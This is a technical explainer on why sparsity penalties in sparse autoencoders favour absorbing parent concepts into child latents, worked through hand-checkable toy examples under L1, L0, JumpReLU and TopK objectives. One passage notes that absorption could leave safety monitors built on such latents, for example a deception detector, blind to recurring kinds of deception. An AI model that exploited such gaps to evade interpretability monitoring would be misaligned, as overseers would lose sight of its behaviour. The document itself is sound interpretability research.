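# Why sparsity penalties reward absorbing parent concepts into child latents

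## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that imply one another

Feature absorption is a systematic error in sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger neural network into parts a person can name. It arises where one concept implies another. For example, every dog is an animal, but an autoencoder with one unit for "animal" and another for "dog" often learns to switch on only the "dog" unit for dogs, instead of both. The "dog" unit then carries the animal information too. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and traced it to the part of the training objective that rewards using few units at a time. The smallest example has two concepts and three kinds of input, so every number can be checked by hand.

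### Activations as sums of directions

When a neural network processes a word or an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activation vector. Reading that list entry by entry seldom works. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that any one direction may involve many neurons. The activation vector $x$ is then a weighted sum,

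$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction that stands for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that concept is present, which for most concepts on most inputs is zero. A *feature*, from here on, is one of these true directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked this picture out in small trained networks and showed that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, at the price of some overlap between their directions. The picture probably doesn't cover everything. In a recent survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point to days and months, which some language models lay out on circles in a plane, and a circle is not a single direction.

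Nobody has the list of features for a real network. In a toy setting, an experimenter can choose the features by picking some directions and deciding how often each is active. The experimenter adds up the active directions, gives the autoencoder only the sums, and then compares the directions it recovers with the original ones.

### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector $x$, computes from it a vector $z$ that is usually much longer, and rebuilds $x$ from $z$:

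$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The entries of $z$ are the activations of the hidden units, or *latents*. (Earlier papers often use "feature" both for the concept in the network and for the unit in the autoencoder, which makes it hard to say that the two disagree. Chanin and colleagues keep the words apart.)

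Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and a decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Its activation $z_i$ is the dot product $e_i \cdot x$ plus a bias if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The latent then adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. The encoder vector therefore determines when the latent fires, and the decoder vector determines the direction it adds. Absorption depends on the fact that these vectors are separate parameters and can point in different directions.

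The experimenter chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training lowers the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt copy. With more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to get this error down, most of them of no use to a reader, so the objective also has to favour solutions in which few latents are active on any given input. The usual form is

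$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

with $S$ a measure of how much latent activity the input needs and $\lambda$ the weight on that measure.

The older choice for $S$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. Gradient descent can use its slope everywhere, but it penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, and so pulls all of them toward zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also points out that halving a latent's encoder parameters and doubling its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's share of the penalty. The usual fix is to hold every decoder vector to length 1; another is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before summing.

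L0 is the number of active latents. An L0 penalty ignores their size, so it doesn't shrink them. But the count changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to estimate one to train with it. Gao and colleagues' TopK autoencoder instead keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, a later variant, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so a complicated input can have more of them than a simple one.

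All of these are proxies for what users want, which is latents that match concepts. Gao and colleagues note in passing that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every input perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, yet reveal no structure. Absorption is a much smaller departure from what users want, so it is harder to notice.

### Parents and children

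Two features form a parent and child when the parent is active whenever the child is, but can also be active without it. Animal and dog are such a pair, as are mathematics and algebra, and the property "starts with S" and the word "short", which is the example Chanin and colleagues use most. Pairs can also form chains, such as animal, bird and owl. The parent must sometimes be active without the child because if two features always occurred together, we couldn't tell from any set of inputs that there were two.

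This definition depends only on when features are active, not on what they mean. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that the corresponding test on latents, where a child latent may fire only when its parent latent does, finds pairs with no sensible relation between them. That is a defect for someone mapping a language model's concepts, but it matters less here because the arithmetic of absorption depends only on which features occur together and how often. The arithmetic would be the same for a pair linked by an accident of the data as for dog and animal.

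The running example has a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Here $p$ represents "animal" and $c$ represents whatever a dog has beyond being an animal, so an input containing a dog is $p + c$. Each feature has strength 1 when active.

| Input | Activation vector | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No animal | $0$ | 75% |
| An animal that is not a dog | $p$ | 20% |
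| A dog | $p + c$ | 5% |

The parent is therefore active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Chanin and colleagues used these rates in their main toy experiment, which also included two unrelated features.

The right angles in the running example are a simplification, but they seem to be a decent first approximation. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) takes parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies, and compares the vectors that trained models assign to them. The difference between child and parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent, and the cosine similarity between child and parent averages about 0.72. In the running example, the cosine between $p + c$ and $p$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, though the close match is partly luck because 0.72 is an average over many layers and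 word pairs. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another in text, and argues that it need not rest on exactly orthogonal concept directions.

### Two codes for the same inputs

The autoencoder has two latents, one per feature, and its biases are zero. The two relevant solutions are the *separate code*, in which each latent writes its own feature and both fire on a dog, and the *absorbed code*, in which the child latent writes both features and the parent latent does not fire on dogs.

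| Code | Latent | What it detects | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Parent latent | Animal | $p$ |
| Separate | Child latent | Dog | $c$ |
| Absorbed | Parent latent | Animal, unless it is a dog | $p$ |
| Absorbed | Child latent | Dog | $p + c$ |

A single latent can implement the rule "animal, unless it is a dog" with one subtraction in the encoder. The parent latent's encoder vector is $p$ in the separate code and $p - c$ in the absorbed code. For an animal that is not a dog, the dot product is $(p - c)\cdot p = 1$, so the latent fires as before. For a dog, it is $(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the latent is off. The child latent has the encoder vector $c$ in both codes, which gives 0 on $p$ and 1 on $p + c$, and only its decoder vector differs.

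Both codes reconstruct every input exactly. When no animal is present, every latent is zero and so is the reconstruction. For an animal that is not a dog, the parent latent contributes $p$ in both codes. For a dog, the separate code adds $p$ from the parent latent to $c$ from the child latent, while in the absorbed code the child latent alone contributes $p + c$. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't favor either code.

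The two codes would give different reconstructions only if $c$ appeared without $p$, as in a dog that is not an animal. The separate code would reconstruct this input correctly. In the absorbed code, the child latent would fire and output $p + c$, wrongly including the animal concept, for an error of $\|p\|^2 = 1$. But the parent–child relation rules this input out, so collecting more data can't distinguish the codes. Any preference for one code must come from the sparsity penalty, and for an L1 penalty a short calculation shows which code it favors.

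*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this failure of the parent latent more generally. It treats concepts as sets of inputs and counts absorption as present whenever the parent latent fails to fire on some part of the child's set that has positive probability. The separate code has no such part, but in the absorbed code it is the whole set of dogs, which has probability 5%.

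Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a wider autoencoder replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones that together cover the same concept. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may be replaced by one for capital L and one for lowercase l. In absorption, the broad latent survives and still looks broad, but it doesn't fire on some inputs that contain the concept. For those inputs, the concept is represented in the decoder vector of another latent that appears to be about something else.

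### A detector with a gap

People usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. For the parent latent in the absorbed code, each of those inputs is an animal. Its decoder vector is exactly $p$, so comparing that vector with the true direction would also show a perfect match. The only evidence against "this latent detects animals" is in the inputs on which the latent is off, which people rarely examine. In the running example, the latent fires only on animals but misses one in five. If cats make up another 5% of inputs, never appear in the same input as a dog, and have a latent that absorbs "animal" in the same way, the parent latent misses two animals in five.

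The misses fall systematically on concepts that have a latent of their own, and users have no list of those concepts. Chanin and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Their best-known case is a latent in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B that appears to detect words starting with S but stays off for the word "short". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current autoencoders on visual data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and found that both complete and graded absorption damaged the hierarchies the autoencoders recovered.

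How much this matters depends on how the latents are used. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for particular features, including ones relevant to safety. Such a monitor needs to catch nearly every instance. If a latent for deception had gaps like those of the "animal" latent, it would miss specific, recurring kinds of deception that had their own latents, and these are presumably among the ones a monitor should catch. Absorption also makes editing less precise, because switching off the "dog" latent in the absorbed code deletes $p + c$, which removes "animal" from the reconstruction as well as "dog".

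In the running example, the experimenter put $p$ and $c$ in separately, so a latent that does not fire on one $p$ in five has not recovered $p$. It is much harder to show that absorption is an error in a language model, where one could object that "animal other than a dog" is a good concept and that the absorbed code is just a different description of the same inputs. Shi and colleagues make a related point about latents that merge correlated features: to call such a latent a mistake, one must first say what the correct answer was, and the network under study may itself have merged the features.

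## Four planted features under an L1 penalty

Both codes rebuild every input exactly, so the one with the smaller total latent activation has the lower loss under an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on planted features and got the absorbed code. In an appendix, they explained this result by calculating that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the child latent takes over the parent direction. Their calculation overstates the reduction because the child latent's decoder vector grows longer as it takes on the parent, and a latent with a longer decoder vector needs less activation for the same output. With decoder vectors held to length 1, about two fifths of the calculated reduction disappears, but the rest still favors absorption.

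### The experiment

Chanin and colleagues planted four features as perpendicular directions of length 1 in a space of 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million inputs, using an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.00003.

This setup is about as easy as the task gets. The four feature directions are perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, so the features don't interfere with one another. There is a latent for every feature, so no two features have to share one. If an autoencoder misses the planted features here, the cause is the objective or the training.

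In the first run, the four features fired independently, and the autoencoder recovered all of them. Each decoder vector matched one true feature, and each encoder vector separated that feature from the other three.

For the second run, Chanin and colleagues let feature 1 be active only when feature 0 was, and changed nothing else. Feature 1 was still active on 5% of inputs, which made it active on one in five of the inputs where feature 0 was. Features 0 and 1 are therefore the parent $p$ and child $c$ of the running example, with the same rates. The trained latents were as follows.

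| Latent | What it detects | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 3 |
| 3 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |

The first two rows show the absorbed code. The last two rows are correct; their numbers are swapped only because the order of latents is arbitrary.

The comparison is convincing because so little differs between the runs. Both have the same directions, firing rates, number of latents and penalty, and the same average number of active features per input, 0.40. Features 2 and 3 also act as a control within the second run. They are as rare as the child and face the same penalty, yet neither leads to absorption, so rarity alone doesn't produce it. But Chanin and colleagues show one autoencoder per condition, so we don't know how often a different random start would give a different result.

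Feature 2's latent does not noticeably absorb $p$, even though feature 2 appears with the parent on 1.25% of inputs. Three quarters of feature 2's appearances come without the parent. If the latent's decoder vector contained a share $\delta$ of $p$, the reconstruction of those inputs would wrongly include some of the parent, adding a squared error of $\delta^2$. With a penalty as weak as 0.00003, that error outweighs the reduction in the L1 penalty for any $\delta$ large enough to notice. The child never appears without the parent, so absorbing $p$ into its latent causes no such error.

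### The cost at each degree of absorption

The calculation in the appendix uses a family of codes that runs from the separate code to the absorbed one. A single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the degree of absorption, fixes both latents:

$$e_p = p - \delta c, \qquad e_c = c, \qquad d_p = p, \qquad d_c = c + \delta p .$$

The vectors $e_p$ and $d_p$ are the parent latent's encoder and decoder, and $e_c$ and $d_c$ are the child latent's. There are no biases. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the separate code, and $\delta = 1$ gives the absorbed code. For values in between, the child latent's decoder includes part of the parent direction, and the parent latent fires at reduced strength on dogs.

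An input with no animal gives zero everywhere. On an animal that is not a dog, $x = p$, the activations are

$$z_p = (p - \delta c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad z_c = c \cdot p = 0 ,$$

and the reconstruction is $p$, whatever $\delta$ is. On a dog, $x = p + c$, they are

$$z_p = (p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_c = c\cdot(p + c) = 1 ,$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c .$$

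The parent latent contributes $\delta p$ less than before and the child latent contributes $\delta p$ more. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every $\delta$, and only the penalty varies.

The L1 cost is 1 on an animal that is not a dog and $(1 - \delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$ on a dog. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs with both features and $p_{10}$ the share with the parent alone. The expected cost is then

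$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} ,$$

and its slope in $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$. In the running example $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the cost falls from 0.30 for the separate code to 0.25 for the absorbed one.

The slope is the same at every $\delta$, so even a small amount of absorption lowers the loss. The slope also doesn't depend on how often the parent appears alone. The coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the whole expression, so a smaller $\lambda$ weakens the pull toward absorption but doesn't reverse it. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, so tuning $\lambda$ doesn't trade reconstruction against sparsity as it usually would.

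Moving along this family takes two coordinated changes, one in the parent latent's encoder and one in the child latent's decoder. A short calculation, which is not in the appendix, suggests how gradient descent can make both. If we start from the separate code and change only the encoder, so that the parent latent's activation on dogs drops from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon$, the penalty on each dog falls by $\lambda\varepsilon$. The reconstruction of each dog now lacks $\varepsilon p$, which adds a squared error of only $\varepsilon^2$, so the change lowers the total loss when $\varepsilon$ is below $\lambda$. The child latent is on for exactly the dogs, so adding $\varepsilon p$ to its decoder vector removes the error, and the encoder can then move again.

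The same steps don't work with the roles exchanged. If the parent latent's decoder included some of $c$, that much of $c$ would appear in the reconstruction of every non-dog animal, and these make up four in five of the parent latent's inputs.

### Decoder vectors of length 1

In the family above, the child latent's decoder vector $c + \delta p$ has length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The child latent's activation on dogs stays at 1. The absorbed code therefore has the same L1 penalty on activations for a dog as for a plain animal, even though $p + c$ is longer than $p$.

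Longer decoder vectors lower the L1 penalty even without absorption, so people who train with this penalty usually control the length. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post about two-dimensional toy data, resets all decoder vectors to length 1 at every training step for this reason. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, includes the same constraint in the L1 problem. He also shows that the other common remedy, weighting each activation by the length of its decoder vector, has the same solutions up to rescaling, so one correction to the calculation covers both remedies.

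Chanin and colleagues do not make this correction, but it takes only a few lines. Divide the child latent's decoder vector by its length and multiply its encoder vector by the same number:

$$d_c = \frac{c + \delta p}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}, \qquad e_c = \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\; c .$$

The child latent now has activation $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ on a dog, and its contribution to the reconstruction is still $c + \delta p$. Nothing else changes. The cost on a dog becomes

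$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} .$$

| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Cost on a dog, original calculation | Cost on a dog, length 1 | Expected cost, original calculation | Expected cost, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 0.288 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.263 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

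The expected penalty now falls from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25. It still falls all the way to the absorbed code, but no longer at a constant rate. The slope of the penalty on a dog is $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is $-1$ at the separate code, as before, and about $-0.29$ at the absorbed code. The incentive to absorb therefore weakens as absorption increases, but it is still present at the absorbed code.

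Results from two follow-up runs by Chanin and colleagues agree with the corrected formula. Absorption was partial in both runs, because the parent's strength varied in one and the child sometimes appeared without the parent in the other. On an input with both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 and the child latent's was 1.27 in the first run. The parent latent's activation should be $1 - \delta$, so $\delta$ is 0.78, and $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$ is 1.27. In the second run the activations were 0.67 and 1.05, so $\delta$ is 0.33, and $\sqrt{1 + 0.33^2}$ is 1.05. The decoder vectors in the original calculation would have given the child latent an activation of 1.00 both times. This comparison is not in their paper, but it suggests that their trained autoencoders had decoder vectors of length 1 and that $\delta$ describes them well, even though the calculation did not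 account for length.

Absorption lowers the expected L1 penalty by 0.029. Multiplied by a $\lambda$ of 0.00003, that reduces the loss by less than one millionth per input. The average squared length of the inputs in the running example is 0.30, more than three hundred thousand times as much. This small incentive was still enough to produce absorption in the trained autoencoder, presumably because the reconstruction error does not penalize absorption.

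### One arrow is shorter than two

The corrected numbers follow from comparing the lengths of two paths. When decoder vectors have length 1, each active latent contributes an arrow as long as its activation. Laid end to end from zero, these arrows form a path to the reconstruction, and the L1 penalty is the length of that path. In the separate code, the path to $p + c$ runs one unit along $p$ and one unit along $c$, following two sides of a square for a total length of 2, while the absorbed code's path is the diagonal, of length $\sqrt{2}$.

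No path is shorter than the straight line between its ends, which is the triangle inequality. For any activations $z_i \ge 0$ and any decoder vectors $d_i$ of length 1 that reconstruct $x$ exactly,

$$\sum_i z_i \;\ge\; \Big\| \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\| = \|x\| .$$

The two sides are equal only when every active latent's decoder vector points in the direction of $x$. So for any single input, the L1 penalty is lowest when one latent reconstructs the entire input.

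A reader commenting on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features* applied this comparison to that post's data, in which every input combined one feature from each of two sets. If both features have strength $A$, latents aligned with the separate features need a total activation proportional to $2A$, while latents aligned with the combinations need only $\sqrt{2}A$. The reader added that something like this is also why people expect an L1 penalty to find true features in the first place. The two remarks are consistent because the shortest path to an input is a straight line, which runs along a true feature when inputs mostly contain one feature at a time, but between the features when two occur together.

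An autoencoder doesn't merge every pair of features that ever occur together, because merging can use up a latent that another feature needs. Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find True Features*, considered an autoencoder with three latents for three features, two of them common and often active together. It can use the first latent for feature 1 alone, the second for feature 2 alone, and the third for the two combined, which reduces total activation whenever they occur together. The first two latents then need negative encoder weights to keep them off when both features are present. No latent is left for feature 3, so the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct it. Till argued that this could still be worthwhile if feature 3 is rare and the L1 coefficient is high. Merging a parent and child doesn't require giving up another feature. The child never appears without the parent, so the autoencoder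 doesn't need a latent that writes $c$ by itself and can use that latent to write $p + c$ instead.

The argument doesn't depend on equal strengths or right angles. Suppose the parent has strength $a$ and the child strength $b$ on every dog, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between their directions. In the separate code a dog costs $a + b$. In the absorbed code it costs the length of $ap + bc$, which is

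$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\rho} .$$

This is less than $a + b$ whenever $\rho$ is less than 1. Some values, calculated from the formula:

| Parent strength $a$ | Child strength $b$ | Cosine $\rho$ | Separate | Absorbed | Saving per dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
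| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For perpendicular features, the saving is always smaller than the weaker of the two strengths, so a faint child gives only a weak incentive to merge. Merging saves less when the two directions are similar and more when they partly oppose each other, because the opposing parts cancel and the merged latent needs a smaller activation.

The encoder can match these changes. The parent latent needs an encoder vector that gives 1 on $p$ and exactly 0 on the dog input, and the child latent needs one that gives 0 on $p$ and a positive number on the dog input. Such vectors exist whenever $p$ and $c$ are not parallel. With more features than dimensions, no set of encoder vectors can separate all the features exactly, so the codes would also differ in reconstruction error and we could no longer compare them on the L1 penalty alone.

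All of this assumes that $a$ and $b$ keep the same ratio on every dog. If the ratio varied, one fixed decoder vector could not match every dog input.

### What the calculation leaves open

Chanin and colleagues compare only the codes in their one family. They say that minimizing the loss favors a larger $\delta$ provided that the autoencoder learns, or is constrained to, encoder and decoder vectors of this form. This is enough to rule out the separate code as a minimum, because a code can't be a minimum if the loss falls in any direction from it. Dorrell also rules out the separate code, using a general condition that no latent in an optimal solution turns on only while another is on. The child latent in the separate code does this. But a loss that falls toward the absorbed code doesn't prove that the absorbed code is the best one, since some code outside the family might have a lower loss.

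For two features, the triangle inequality settles that question, though this step goes beyond Chanin and colleagues' proof. The L1 penalty of an exact reconstruction is at least the length of the input, which is 1 for an animal that is not a dog and $\sqrt{2}$ for a dog. The expected penalty is therefore at least $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.27, for any number of latents and any decoder directions. The absorbed code reaches this minimum. With two latents, it is the only code that does, because one decoder vector must point along $p$ and the other along $p + c$.

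Exact reconstruction is a small idealization, because under an L1 penalty the loss is lowest when each latent fires slightly too weakly. Allowing for this does not change the ranking of the two codes for any $\lambda$ up to 2. For a single latent pointing along an input of length $m$, the loss $(m - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = m - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. The loss on a dog is then $\sqrt{2}\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ in the absorbed code and $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ in the separate code. The first is smaller for every $\lambda$ up to 2, where the separate code's latents reach zero. By the triangle inequality, no code without biases can have a loss below $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$ on an input of length $m \ge \lambda/2$, so the absorbed code remains the optimum below $\lambda = 2$ when errors are allowed. At the $\lambda$ of the experiment, each activation would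 fall short by 0.000015.

This proof of optimality works because two latents are enough to give each of the two nonzero inputs its own. The four-feature experiment has only four latents for eleven different nonzero inputs, such as a dog together with feature 2. On that input the L1 penalty is 3 for the separate code and $\sqrt{2} + 1$, or about 2.41, for the absorbed code, so absorption reduces the penalty by as much as it does on a dog alone. But the lower bound is now $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, and neither code attains it. The absorbed code still has a lower penalty than the separate one, though neither argument shows that it is the best of all codes with four latents. With enough latents, it wouldn't be the best. Dorrell finds that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the optimal solution assigns a separate latent to every direction in which the data contain an input.

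Training may not reach the optimum. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that reconstruction error alone does little to identify features. In one of their examples with four planted features, the autoencoder reached almost zero error with directions that matched none of the four. They also prove that the loss has many partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement, and that training can get stuck there. By their account, hierarchies of concepts produce partial minima that look like absorption, such as one latent for border collies and another for the remaining breeds of dog.

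That result is relevant to whether training can stall, but it doesn't explain why an L1 penalty would favor absorption, because the loss that Tang and colleagues analyze has no L1 term. They also replace the true loss with an approximation that weights each feature by how often it is active alone. In the running example the child is never active alone, so the approximation would give it zero weight.

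Some direct evidence suggests that small autoencoders don't reach their optimum. In a comment on the composed-features post, Till pointed out that when the two features in each input always had equal strength, the best decoder vectors would lie exactly on the diagonals, but very few of the tested settings came close to this. He suspected that two dimensions leave training too little room to get around local minima. Chanin and colleagues trained in 50 dimensions, and their parent and child latents ended up in the absorbed code.

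## Counting active latents instead: L0, JumpReLU and TopK

An L1 penalty depends on the size of activations, so absorption might be a side effect of measuring size, and a penalty that only counts active latents might avoid it. The running example shows that it doesn't. Both codes use one latent on an animal that is not a dog. On a dog, the separate code uses two latents and the absorbed code uses one. The expected L0 of the separate code is therefore

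$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30 ,$$

and that of the absorbed code is $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$. Both codes reconstruct every input exactly, so any L0 penalty, however small, favors the absorbed one. Every nonzero input needs at least one active latent, so no exact code has an expected L0 below 0.25.

Absorption lowers the expected L0 by a sixth, but it lowers the L1 penalty by only about a tenth when decoder vectors have length 1. The L0 reduction also doesn't depend on the features' strength or the angle between them. A weak child feature therefore creates as much incentive for absorption as a strong one under an L0 penalty, but only a small incentive under an L1 penalty.

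### A slope and a step

An L1 penalty rewards partial absorption, while an L0 penalty rewards only complete absorption. When the degree of absorption $\delta$ is below 1, the parent latent still fires on dogs with activation $1 - \delta$. The L1 penalty therefore falls with every small increase in $\delta$, but L0 stays at 2 on a dog and drops to 1 only when the parent latent stops firing.

Between these extremes are penalties that raise each activation to a power $q$ between 0 and 1 and then add the results. With the decoder vectors of the original $\delta$ family, the cost on a dog is

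$$(1 - \delta)^q + 1 .$$

The penalty raises each activation to the power $q$ and then adds the results. Adding the activations first and raising the total to the power $1/q$ would give $(2 - \delta)^{1/q}$, which also falls as $\delta$ grows but has the wrong shape. For $q = 1/2$, it starts at 4 and is steepest at the separate code. The correct penalty starts at 2, and its slope, $-q(1-\delta)^{q-1}$, is gentlest at the separate code and steepens without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1.

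Another compromise, from an Anthropic training recipe, replaces the count of active latents with a sum of smoother terms. When decoder vectors have length 1, each term is $\tanh(cz)$, which is close to 1 for a clearly active latent and falls smoothly to 0 as the activation $z$ does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) followed this recipe in *Sparse but Wrong* and set $c$ to 4 in their language-model runs. The following table gives the value of each penalty on a dog, again with decoder vectors of length 1. The last four columns are calculated from the formulas.

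| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | L1 | Power $q = 1/2$ | $\tanh(4z)$ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1 |

The closer a penalty is to a pure count, the more full absorption reduces it, but the less it pushes an autoencoder that already has the separate code towards absorption. At $\delta = 0$, the penalty's slope is $-1$ for L1, $-0.5$ for the square root, about $-0.005$ for the tanh and zero for L0.

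### When a threshold makes silence worthwhile

In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent has a threshold $\theta$. The latent outputs its pre-activation (the encoder's dot product plus the bias) if that exceeds $\theta$, and zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained these autoencoders on squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent.

A threshold lets the parent latent go silent on dogs before $\delta$ reaches 1. Its pre-activation is 1 on an animal that is not a dog and $1 - \delta$ on a dog. Any threshold between these values leaves the latent on for plain animals and off for dogs. The reconstruction of a dog is then $c + \delta p$, which lacks $(1 - \delta)p$. Silence adds a squared error of $(1-\delta)^2$ and saves $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss when

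$$(1 - \delta)^2 < \lambda, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta > 1 - \sqrt{\lambda} .$$

With a penalty of 0.04 per active latent, the parent latent's activation on dogs must fall below 0.2 before turning it off lowers the loss. With a penalty of 0.25, it only has to fall below 0.5. Once the parent latent is off, training reduces the remaining error by moving the child latent's decoder vector the rest of the way to $p + c$.

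Changing the threshold alone can't turn the separate code into the absorbed one. At $\delta = 0$ the parent latent has the same pre-activation on dogs as on other animals, so no threshold distinguishes them. The encoder has to change first, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the other parameters are trained only to reconstruct. Each threshold moves depending on how $\lambda$ compares with the error that silencing activations just above it would cause. In the running example, reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ and no pre-activation lies near a threshold set well below 1, so an autoencoder that started at the separate code would stay there, even though the absorbed code has a lower loss.

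Real training starts from random weights, and feature strengths vary between inputs, so this stationary point may not protect much against absorption. The latent that detects words starting with S but misses "short" comes from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a direct L0 penalty. Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every set of language-model autoencoders they tested, including these.

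With JumpReLU, a stable L0 can also be misleading. In a toy setting with 50 correlated features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the trained L0 stayed near the true average number of active features over a wide range of $\lambda$, which they attribute to the training recipe. The running example has a similar plateau, but at an L0 below the true average. Under an exact L0 penalty, the absorbed code has the lowest possible loss for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, because leaving a plain animal unreconstructed adds 1 to the loss, while activating one latent adds only $\lambda$. The best L0 over that range is therefore 0.25, while the true average number of active features is 0.30. When the data contain parents and children, an L0 that stays steady as $\lambda$ changes may be the L0 of the absorbed code.

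### A budget that fits only one code

TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty in the loss, so they can reward absorption only through reconstruction error. This happens when the limit on active latents is too low for the separate code. In the running example, a TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can keep only one latent per input. The separate code then loses either $p$ or $c$ on every dog, which gives an error of 1 on 5% of inputs, while the absorbed code still reconstructs every input. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active latents per input, and an average of at least 0.25 but below 0.30 is enough for the absorbed code but not for the separate one.

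Chanin and colleagues tested this with BatchTopK. They used twelve perpendicular features of strength 1, because with only four, $k$ is large relative to the number of latents and the autoencoder doesn't learn the right features. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, and the child fired on 60% of those inputs and on no others. The other ten features fired independently, each on 15% of inputs. The paper's text gives $k = 2$, but a figure caption gives 12. The text is almost certainly right, since $k = 12$ would allow all twelve latents to fire on every input.

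The autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors showed the same absorption pattern as with an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues explain that absorption allows better reconstruction at a given $k$. The following count, which they don't give, shows how close the budget was.

| Contribution to average L0 | Separate code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the parent but not the child (16%) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
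| Inputs with both (24%) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| The ten other features | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Total | 2.14 | 1.90 |

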